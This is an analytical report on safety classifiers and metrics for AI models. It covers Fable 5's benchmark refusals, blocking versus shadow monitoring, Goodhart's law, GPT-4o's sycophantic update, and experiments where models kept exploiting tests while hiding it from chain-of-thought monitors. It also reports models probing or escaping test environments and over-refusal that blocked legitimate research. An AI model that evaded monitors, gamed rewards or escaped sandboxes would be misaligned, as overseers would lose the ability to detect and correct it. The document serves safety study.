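Tests by other organisations give a better idea of how much the launch settings hindered people in the blocked subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports several of these results, including two sets of scores that Vals AI published for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model's rank fell from 2nd to 94th.

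If both scores come from the same set of answers, Fable 5 scored lower mostly because it refused questions, not because it was bad at science. In that case, the difference of 37.6 percentage points is the share of the test that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The system therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly. Fable 5 was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered.

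Each score was accurate for some users. People using Anthropic's own apps got the fallback automatically, so the higher score is closer to their experience. Developers using the API got a refusal and no answer unless they had enabled the fallback. The overall score on Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when the scoring method changed, so this average obscures the problem, as does the figure of 5% of sessions.

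Switching models partway through a long task also caused problems. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the tasks, because the classifiers determined which ones were switched to Opus 4.8.

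### Do the premises hold for Fable 5?

Some of the requests Anthropic wanted to stop could probably lead to a catastrophe. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company said in September it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Both claims come from Anthropic, which has an interest in defending its safeguards, but it would be reckless to assume that no such users exist.

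This doesn't justify every block. Falling back to Opus 4.8 prevents only the additional harm that Fable 5 would have enabled, and harmless users lose only the additional help that Fable 5 would have given. Both are close to zero for "What is protein?" but may be large for advanced molecular design. So although false blocks are mild for the average user, they do the most damage to researchers whose legitimate work most resembles dangerous work.

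Anthropic narrowed the biology block about two months after launch, which supports the claim that broad blocks can be temporary. But an operator has stronger reasons to widen a block than to narrow it. One publicised bypass cost Anthropic 19 days of sales of its best model, while a false alarm usually leads only to a complaint. The July classifier widened the block after a bypass that Anthropic itself considered minor. In November, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks.

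The premise about withholding the model is the weakest, because Anthropic could have measured the false alarms without delaying the release. Anthropic had already withheld its most capable model, Mythos Preview, from all but selected partners in April, and it says that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. That estimate seems fair, since the retrained classifier arrived after about two months. But Anthropic could have run any classifier that reads only text over harmless questions from existing Opus traffic, or over a few hundred exam questions, as seconds0 did. This wouldn't have improved the classifier, but users would have known before they paid which subjects the model would refuse.

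Anthropic could also have considered who was asking. It began opening its biology programme to vetted scientists around the start of September. By October it had three levels of access for cybersecurity professionals, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). In 50 trials of simulated attacks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked ordinary users at the first prompt in every trial. They blocked 46 trials at some point for approved defenders, and none for approved teams that test systems by attacking them.

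The safeguards are supposed to stop most such tasks, so these figures aren't error rates. They still show that an operator can decide what to block based on a user's permissions as well as the wording of a request. However, checking applicants takes days or weeks, and individual researchers can't get the access meant for attack testing.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Critics mainly complained that scientists and AI researchers had lost a useful tool, that Anthropic had damaged users' trust, and that nobody independent could check its claims. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said the policies were applied unevenly and suggested that Anthropic wanted to protect its lead. A commercial motive is hard to rule out for the safeguards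 on AI development and distillation, since both make it harder to build a rival to Claude. It is less plausible for biology, where Anthropic loses business by blocking paying researchers.

The complaint about independent checking is partly right. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the July update and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Those tests measured resistance to attack, not false alarms. Outsiders could count refusals, but Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so the count would soon be out of date. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to submit its private questions under that policy.

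Anthropic replies that broad safeguards let it release Fable 5 safely and quickly to people working in other fields, and that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal. It also says it needs the retained data to detect complex attacks and find false positives. The first part of this reply is persuasive for programmers and office workers, who got a better model months earlier with little disruption, but it offers much less to a virologist.

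Trust has been harder to restore than access. In late November 2026, several users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the company blamed some of the complaints on the model being overcautious. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a spokesman also acknowledged that Anthropic had weakened answers about AI research for two days after Fable 5's launch. By then, one of the accusers had built a tool to keep his work away from Claude.

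The accusations rest mostly on individual experiences and on Claude's apologies, which are poor evidence because chatbots apologise for almost anything. Anthropic also says it limits Fable 5.2's ability to do AI research, which is another source of distrust besides the hidden safeguard. But users who know that a company once secretly weakened answers have some reason to suspect it of doing so again when they get a bad answer.

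### A case where false blocks are cheap

Anthropic had a much stronger case for blocking before the error rates were known inside its own test environments. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built and deployed within about a month. The classifier looks for a model that is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly has internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

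The post gives no error rates, but the decision doesn't depend much on them. A false block ends one test run out of many thousands. No customer loses any work, and the person who gets the alert can review the run and restart it. A miss could lead to an attack on another company's systems. Because every block also produces an alert, Anthropic can start estimating the classifier's precision on the first day.

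Waiting was practical in this case too, because Anthropic could pause its cybersecurity evaluations while it put the new measures in place. Pausing a paid product would have cost much more.

Even these false blocks can make the evaluation underestimate what the model can do, because a classifier that often mistakes ordinary persistence for an attempt to escape will end the runs in which the model tries hardest. Staff also need to check the alerts carefully. In a separate review of training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

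### When to block first and when to observe first

Blocking before the error rates are known is defensible if a single harmful output could do irreparable damage and people couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere. Users who are wrongly blocked need a notice, a usable substitute and a realistic way to regain access. Fable 5's visible safeguards met most of these conditions for ordinary users, but its hidden safeguard didn't notify the users it affected.

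The operator also has to start measuring at once. It can still estimate a metric's precision while blocking, by reviewing a random sample of blocked requests just as it would review flags in shadow mode. The main difference is that users change their behaviour after a block. The operator should also set a date for reviewing how broad the block is, because otherwise the only pressure to narrow it will come from complaints.

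Misses are harder to measure, but a second metric can help by flagging exchanges that the first one let through. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes one that Anthropic has had since June. Claude assesses each conversation after answering, without blocking anything. On Fable 5, it identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't include harm that both missed.

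Observing first is better when one miss does limited harm, when an existing safeguard already stops the worst cases, or when experts disagree about what counts as harmful. With a score for emotional reliance, for example, the harm usually develops over weeks, clinicians disagree about many cases, and cutting off a lonely person mid-conversation could itself be harmful. A month in shadow mode would do little harm by comparison, as long as the safeguards for users at risk of suicide stayed on.

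An operator can also block a narrow set of clearly dangerous requests from the start while running a broader classifier for the same kind of harm in shadow mode. This is defensible only if the requests that only the broader classifier would block can't lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it decided that this was no longer enough for Fable 5. It believed that some of the requests outside that set could lead to a catastrophe, which is its best reason for having blocked nearly all of biology at launch. That belief doesn't justify leaving users to discover the block for themselves.

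## What happens when a model or a team is optimised against the metric?

In shadow mode, a metric scores outputs that nobody has selected for their scores. That changes when a developer trains the model to score well, a product redrafts a blocked answer until a version passes, or a manager rewards a team for lowering the flag rate. Each of these can improve the score without reducing the harm, so the error rates measured in shadow mode may no longer apply.

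### Goodhart's law and its mechanisms

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

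Their basic model closely resembles a blocking metric. A regulator can't observe what it cares about, so it measures a proxy and permits only cases where the proxy is above a threshold.

The regressional mechanism requires only random error. An output can get an excellent safety score because it is very safe or because random error raised its score, so the outputs with the best scores are usually less safe than they look. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, because someone who knows how large the errors are can discount the scores accordingly.

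In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes outputs outside the range where the score used to work. Among ordinary answers to distressed users, warmer ones may well be safer. But a model trained to be as warm as possible may end up agreeing with everything, including a delusion. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than random error because the change can be sudden.

The causal mechanism operates when someone changes a feature that accompanies safety but doesn't cause it. Suppose careful answers about self-harm usually include a helpline number, and a classifier has learned to give answers with the number good scores. The operator could then raise the scores of all answers, including harmful ones, by adding the number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about length. Long answers may be better because they are more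 informative, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial mechanism, someone with different goals adapts to the metric, such as a user who wants a forbidden answer. A model could in principle do this too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models of 2022 as too weak for it, but warned that its results might break down once models became capable enough. Incentives can have the same effect, as in the possibly untrue story that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

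### Choosing the best of many outputs

To calculate the regressional effect, suppose a higher score means a safer output, and the score is the sum of true safety and an independent error. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the standard deviation of the score is √2, or about 1.41. If a system generates 1,000 outputs and picks the one with the highest score, that score will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6. Safety and error contribute equally to it on average, so the output's true safety will average only about 2.3.

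That is still much safer than an average output, and choosing from more outputs would improve it further. The operator's only mistake would be to think it had achieved 4.6.

The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. As a simple approximation, suppose that 1 output in 500 gets a score of 10 regardless of how safe it is, perhaps because the classifier can't handle its format. The other outputs behave as before.

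| Outputs to choose from | Best score, bell-curve errors only | Its true safety | Chance of picking a freak score of 10 | Average true safety with freak scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 86% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

With freak scores, choosing from 100 outputs is better than choosing from 10, but choosing from 10,000 is no better than picking at random.

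*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how closely a proxy and the true goal remain correlated among the cases that score highest on the proxy. When the goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a limited range and the error has an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than a bell curve, the correlation reaches zero and further selection is useless but harmless. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative and further selection does damage.

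For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the bell-curve example, the correlation is only 0.71, yet choosing the best of 1,000 works fairly well. An operator therefore can't infer how hard it can safely optimise from a high correlation in an offline test, because that depends on rare, large errors that the test may not contain. A test on 250 outputs would include none of the freak scores in the example about 61% of the time.

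In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They conclude that there must be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. That much broader claim also depends on their view of how such systems would seek power, but the narrower point applies to a safety metric. An operator can find the turning point only by checking the selected outputs without relying on the metric, and may already have passed it by then.

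### How a block can select harmful outputs

Blocking outputs can also optimise against the metric, even if nobody trains on its scores. Suppose a metric catches 98% of harmful drafts, and the product generates a new draft after each block, up to 50 in total. If the drafts are independent, the chance of blocking 50 harmful drafts in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The metric's recall per request is therefore only about 36%, and a harmful draft gets through the other 64% of the time.

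For 100 harmful requests, the log would contain about 3,100 blocks and 64 harmful answers that passed, so someone who counted drafts would conclude that the metric was catching 98% of the harm. Looking at the highest-scoring blocked drafts wouldn't reveal the 64 answers, because they all scored below the threshold.

Limiting the number of tries greatly reduces the chance that at least one draft gets past the metric. With three drafts instead of 50, that chance is about 6%. To keep it that low with 50 drafts, the metric would have to catch about 99.9% of such drafts.

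The 64% depends heavily on the assumption that each draft has an independent chance of getting past the metric. If the metric misses every draft for 2% of harmful requests and catches every draft for the rest, the figure stays at 2% however many times the model retries. Most systems probably fall between these two cases. But if the model learns from each refusal, later drafts may be more likely to get through than earlier ones, and the figure could exceed 64%.

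Retries also have a legitimate use. If the metric wrongly blocks 2% of harmless drafts, one independent retry cuts the share of users with harmless requests who get no answer to 0.04%. The operator could keep this benefit by allowing one or two retries and raising an alert after a longer run of blocks.

The problem is more serious for agents that work for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that because such models are persistent, they have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI observed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured and paused access. Before restoring access to a limited group, it added monitoring of the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent does in a task. Such monitoring can count repeated attempts, which a metric that judges each action separately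 can't.

Selection can also carry over from one model to the next. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, the metric blocks 90% of those, and the company trains its next model on the conversations that passed. About 0.1% of the training data would then be harmful, and all of it would be harm that the metric misses. If the new model imitates its training data closely, the metric will flag almost nothing, and its recall on the remaining harm will be close to zero. A team watching only the flag rate would think it had eliminated the harm, when it had reduced it by about 90%.

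### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this in a major chatbot involved an ordinary measure of what users liked. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

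OpenAI trains these models partly with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The addition was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

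OpenAI had tested the update before release, and its offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't explicitly report sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but its release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. The company chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

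The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured what the training had optimised. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not it has become better for its users. The testers' unease was less precise, but it didn't come from the feedback used in training.

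By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Measuring the model on live traffic revealed the problem within days, but only after the update had reached all users.

OpenAI then said it would treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Blocking a release on such soft evidence is easier to defend than blocking an answer to a single user, because if the testers are wrong, users just keep the old model for a few more weeks.

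OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed them one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The August 2025 claim that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic also comes from OpenAI.

### A team with a target

A team can put the same pressure on a metric without changing the model. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that using metrics naively can distort a system in ways that undermine its original goal. Under Campbell's law, an older version of this idea, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

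Suppose a manager tells a safety team to halve its flag rate because customers are complaining about false alarms. The team could spend months retraining the classifier or raise the threshold in an afternoon. The table uses the earlier example of a metric that flags 500 of one million exchanges, 10 of which are harmful. The figures after the change are invented.

| | Before | After raising the threshold |
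|---|---|---|
| Flags | 500 | 250 |
| Wrong flags | 491 | 244 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 9 | 6 |

The team has met its target. It now wrongly flags about half as many users as before, with slightly better precision, but it has also cut recall from 90% to 60%. The flagged exchanges would not reveal the fall in recall, so the team may believe that it has improved the metric.

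The team could get a similar result by narrowing the definition of harm, leaving a troublesome product out of the count, or reporting flags per message instead of per conversation. Each change might be justified, but a narrower definition affects the metric's construct validity, and a chart of the flag rate wouldn't show why the rate had dropped.

A team rewarded for blocking more could instead lower the threshold and report thousands of extra blocked outputs, most of them harmless. The manager could reduce both temptations by having people whose bonuses don't depend on the flag rate choose the threshold, and by requiring every report of the flag rate to include recall on a fixed set of expert-written cases. This would slow legitimate changes, because the product team would need another group's agreement to fix an obvious false alarm.

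### Training a model against its monitor

A developer that can detect bad behaviour will be tempted to train the model to avoid it by subtracting the metric's score from the reward. But the model can lower its score either by stopping the behaviour or by continuing it in a way the metric doesn't detect.

Suppose cheating on a task earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, and a flag subtracts 1. Flagged cheating then earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt. But unflagged cheating earns 1, so training will favour it if the model ever comes across it. The penalty works as intended only if unflagged cheating is hard for the model to find or an honest attempt earns at least as much.

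Many experiments test this on the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Monitoring it is useful because models sometimes state there that they intend to cheat. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises an early result from Baker and colleagues, who showed in March 2025 that penalising a model for what a chain-of-thought monitor finds can suppress the visible evidence faster than the behaviour.

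Later studies that Zhou and Tao review mostly point the same way:

- Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the result, a model may keep the unwanted behaviour and stop discussing it.
- MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training incentives made models harder to monitor, even after controlling for how accurately the models did their tasks.
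- Gupta and Jenner (2025) and McGuinness and colleagues (2025) found that probes are vulnerable too. Models could keep the behaviour while the probes stopped detecting it, and this also defeated probes that had played no part in the training.

In their own experiment, Zhou and Tao tested whether a low score after training means that the behaviour has gone. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve short programming problems, with a reward that depended mainly on one test the model could see. They also ran hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, and counted an answer as an exploit if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. A sincere attempt with a bug could also fit that definition, but human reviewers put 82% of 126 such answers from the run without a monitor into a single category of cheating.

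The researchers first tested four monitors offline on 256 answers. An LLM judge did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.505, so they dropped it. The other three passed. One was a probe, and the other two estimated how early the model had settled on its final answer, one using five points in its reasoning and the other using a single point. The researchers then trained three models against each of these three monitors, changing only the random seed, and checked 128 answers from each model after training.

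| Monitor used in training | AUROC in the offline test | Monitor's typical score after training | Exploits in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98% |
| Probe | 0.775 | Almost zero | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| Early-answer estimate, five points | 0.751 | Zero | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early-answer estimate, one point | 0.732 | Zero | 9%, 13%, 93% |

In all six runs with the early-answer monitors, the median score was zero, but the share of exploits ranged from 9% to 94%. With the one-point monitor, the run with 93% exploits had an average score of 0.02, while the two runs with fewer exploits averaged 0.13 and 0.15. Choosing the model with the lowest average score would therefore have meant choosing the one with the most exploits.

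The probe failed for the more mundane reason that the researchers read it at the end of the model's code in the offline test, but the training software read it after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully. The score there was almost zero from the first recorded step, so the penalty had almost no effect. This resembles the kidney model in Toronto that failed because of a file format. A team could catch this kind of problem by sending a few known exploits through the training software and checking that their scores rise.

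The experiment is good evidence that the behaviour can occur despite a near-zero score, since a few clear examples are enough to show that. It is weak evidence about how often this happens, because the team used one small model, one kind of task and three runs per monitor, and the monitors were only moderately accurate to begin with. The better runs might also have got worse if training had continued past 120 steps. Even those runs had exploits in 9% to 16% of answers, so Zhou and Tao don't count them as controlled.

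### When training against a monitor has worked

Such training doesn't always fail. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), whose setup Zhou and Tao adapted, found that the outcome depends on the strength of the detector, the optimisation pressure and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Cheating and evasion of the probe were common when the drift penalty was small, but models became honest when both the drift penalty and the penalty for being flagged were large enough.

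A likely explanation is that a model held close to its starting point has less room to find undetected ways to cheat. The same restriction would limit how much else the model can learn, so a developer that wants large gains in ability may not accept it.

Another approach uses the detector to choose training examples. Wang and colleagues (2026) discarded flagged answers and trained on the rest, which reduced the cheating they could detect. This is promising, but it doesn't show what happens to undetected cheating. Li and colleagues (2026) found that monitors trained on examples where researchers had told a model to cheat may miss cheating that arises in reinforcement learning.

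The evidence therefore supports training against a metric in some settings, provided the developer has another way to check the behaviour. Zhou and Tao used hidden tests to determine whether a program worked. No similar test exists for emotional reliance, or for whether a chemistry answer would help someone build a weapon.

### Grading the chain of thought by accident

Some developers have decided to keep chain-of-thought monitoring out of the reward. OpenAI has argued that reinforcement learning can teach a model that its reasoning is private and won't be penalised. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the reasoning should contain information about how the model got there.

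This policy has been hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that automated graders had been able to read the chain of thought (CoT) in some reinforcement learning (RL) training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system found the mistake in past runs. OpenAI saw no clear reduction in how well it could monitor these models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

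*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's evidence about a grader that accidentally had access to the model's reasoning. The grader had rated 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that this access had no easily measured effect on the grader's ratings and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during training. The reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

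The remaining concern is rare events. Suppose the model had mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader had marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million trajectories overall, far too few to shift an average. The training could still have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal, possibly without changing the monitorability score. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed something of this kind.

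OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one graded more samples than the accident had affected in any released model, and the properties they looked at did not change substantially. But the reviewer pointed out that a model's willingness to mention bad intentions might be more sensitive to grading than, for example, how confident its reasoning sounds.

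Anthropic made a similar mistake. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training.

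Even perfect compliance might not preserve the metric. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which supervising only a model's outputs also made its reasoning less informative, including on other tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. It also found that better base models can do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

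### Safeguards and their costs

**Developers should keep the metric out of the reward.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives initial guidelines for the evidence developers should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. One guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. The guidelines still include monitoring during training, which is used to alert someone on call and pause the run but not to grade the reasoning. They also recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments.

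The main drawback of not training against the metric is that the developer gives up a signal that might have made the model safer. For example, the developer may read in the chain of thought that a model intends to cheat but be unable to train directly against that reasoning. The developer can instead fix the task that made cheating worthwhile, but this takes longer.

People can also optimise for a metric that isn't in the reward, through the decisions they make. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. In the bell-curve example, that version's score would overstate its true safety by about 1.1 standard deviations. This is much weaker pressure than training on the score, but the company should still measure the chosen version again with a different metric.

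**The operator can hold back a second metric** that nobody uses for training, thresholds or release decisions, and compare it with the first. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the first metric gives the chosen output a score of 4.6. A second metric with equally large but independent errors would give it about 2.3 on average, and the gap would reveal the problem. If the metrics shared half of the variance in their errors, the second score would be about 3.4. If their errors were identical, the second score would also be 4.6, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

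Two probes trained on the same examples are therefore a poor pair, particularly since evasion learned against some probes has also worked against probes not used in training. A probe and a panel of clinicians would be better but much more expensive. The operator also has to reserve one metric for monitoring, even though it could have used that metric to block harm. Each time the team changes the model in response to the second metric's results, it optimises slightly against that metric, which becomes less useful as an independent check.

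OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it checks monitorability during training and before deployment, and that it also relies on isolated test environments and other controls so that no single safeguard has to work every time.

**An audit with fresh human labels** has people review a random sample of new outputs without seeing the scores. This takes little work when the behaviour is common. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, running the hidden tests on ten random answers would nearly always distinguish a model with 93% exploits from one with 9%. With a harm rate of 10%, reviewing 400 outputs would give an estimate accurate to about 3 percentage points and take about 33 hours at five minutes each. For very rare harms, the audit would again need new cases written by specialists.

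The new cases should differ from those used in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An audit that always left the coin in its usual place would have missed this.

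Goodhart's law can apply to human labels too. The thumbs-up in ChatGPT was a human label, and it became less useful as a measure when OpenAI trained on it. Audit labels should come from people who judge harm by a written definition. The team should keep these labels out of the next round of training, even though it would like to train on fresh expert labels.

**Limiting who sees the score makes it harder to optimise against.** The operator can tell a user that it blocked an answer, and how to appeal, without revealing the score or how close it was to the threshold. It can also give a product team weekly totals instead of each output's score.

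Keeping scores secret makes honest work harder. An engineer who can't see them will take longer to find out why harmless requests trigger blocks, and a user with a good case for appeal will know less about what went wrong. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the company's claims, so somebody independent needs access.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, using selected models, training data and records of training changes. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply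 because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

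## When is a metric ready to block, and what must be watched afterwards?

Before anyone reads the trial data, an operator can set a promotion test, which is a list of results the metric must achieve before it may block outputs. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch its metric can usually find something encouraging in the data. It can point to recall if precision is disappointing, or report the average across languages if the metric does badly in one of them.

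### A promotion test for one metric

Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges a day (the numbers here are invented), and its operator wants to block answers that help people run scams. At the operator's chosen threshold, a new safety classifier flags about 300 exchanges a day. The operator considers a missed scam three times as bad as a wrong block, so it should block an answer when the chance that it helps a scam is above 25%.

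| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Definition of the harm | Practical help with deceiving someone into handing over money or account details. Fiction, news and fraud-prevention training don't count |
| Precision of all flags | At least 220 harmful in a random sample of 400, so that the 95% confidence interval starts at 50% |
| Precision near the threshold | At least 48 harmful in a random sample of 150 from the lowest-scoring fifth of flags, so that the interval starts at 25% |
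| False-positive rate overall | Upper 95% limit of 0.02% |
| False-positive rate in each language and user group | Upper 95% limit of 0.05% |
| Recall on expert-made cases | At least 254 of 300, and at least 35 of 50 for each of six kinds of scam |
| Shadow run | 28 days in a row without changes to the classifier, the threshold or the chatbot |
| Who decides | A named manager outside the classifier and product teams |
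| Withdrawal | Back to alerts if fewer than 40 of 100 randomly chosen blocks in a week are correct, or if any group's false-positive rate passes 0.1% |

The 25% requirement comes from the cost rule, which applies to each exchange, not to the average flag. If flags near the threshold fail this requirement, the operator should raise the threshold, even if overall precision is good. The 50% requirement, that at least half of the blocked answers should be harmful, is a policy choice.

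The required counts allow for sampling error. If 200 of the 400 sampled flags were harmful, the estimated precision would be 50%, but the true precision could easily be 46%.

The limit for each language is hard to test where traffic is low. By the rule of three, a language needs at least 6,000 harmless exchanges during the run to show a rate below 0.05%, even if the classifier flags none of them. The operator should decide in advance how to handle languages with less traffic. Using the classifier only for alerts in those languages avoids blocking without evidence but lets more scams through.

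The withdrawal rule should rarely fire by accident. If the true precision stays at 55%, a weekly sample of 100 blocks has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing fewer than 40 correct ones. If precision falls to 30%, the rule fires in the first week about 98% of the time.

### Why a repaired rule needs a fresh trial

Suppose the first run fails, with 200 harmful exchanges among the 400 sampled flags. The team notices that 60 of the 200 wrong flags come from companies that teach bank staff to recognise scams, and it adds an exception for training material. Without those 60, the result would be 200 out of 340, or 59%, with an interval starting at about 54%, so the classifier would appear to pass.

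This result is too favourable because the team chose the exception to suit these same flags, a problem with any fix made during a trial. The exception may also let real scams through unflagged, so nobody can find them by reading flags. The operator therefore has to repeat both the recall test and the 28-day run.

A team can also pass a fresh trial by luck if it tries often enough. A classifier with a true precision of 50% has about a 2.5% chance of meeting the first precision requirement. If the team runs ten trials, each after a small change, the chance of meeting it at least once is more than one in five. The operator should therefore record failed trials and report them alongside the successful one.

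### Blocking for a small share of users

Once the classifier passes, the operator can turn on blocking for a random 1% of accounts. The operator should randomise by account rather than by request, because otherwise the system might block a user's first attempt and answer the second, making it impossible to tell how people react to consistent blocking.

With 300 flags a day, blocking on 1% of accounts would produce about 3 blocks a day, which is enough to check whether the notice appears, but not much else. At 10% of accounts, four weeks would produce about 840 blocks. A control group of the same size keeps the old safeguards, and the system records the new classifier's flags for that group without acting on them.

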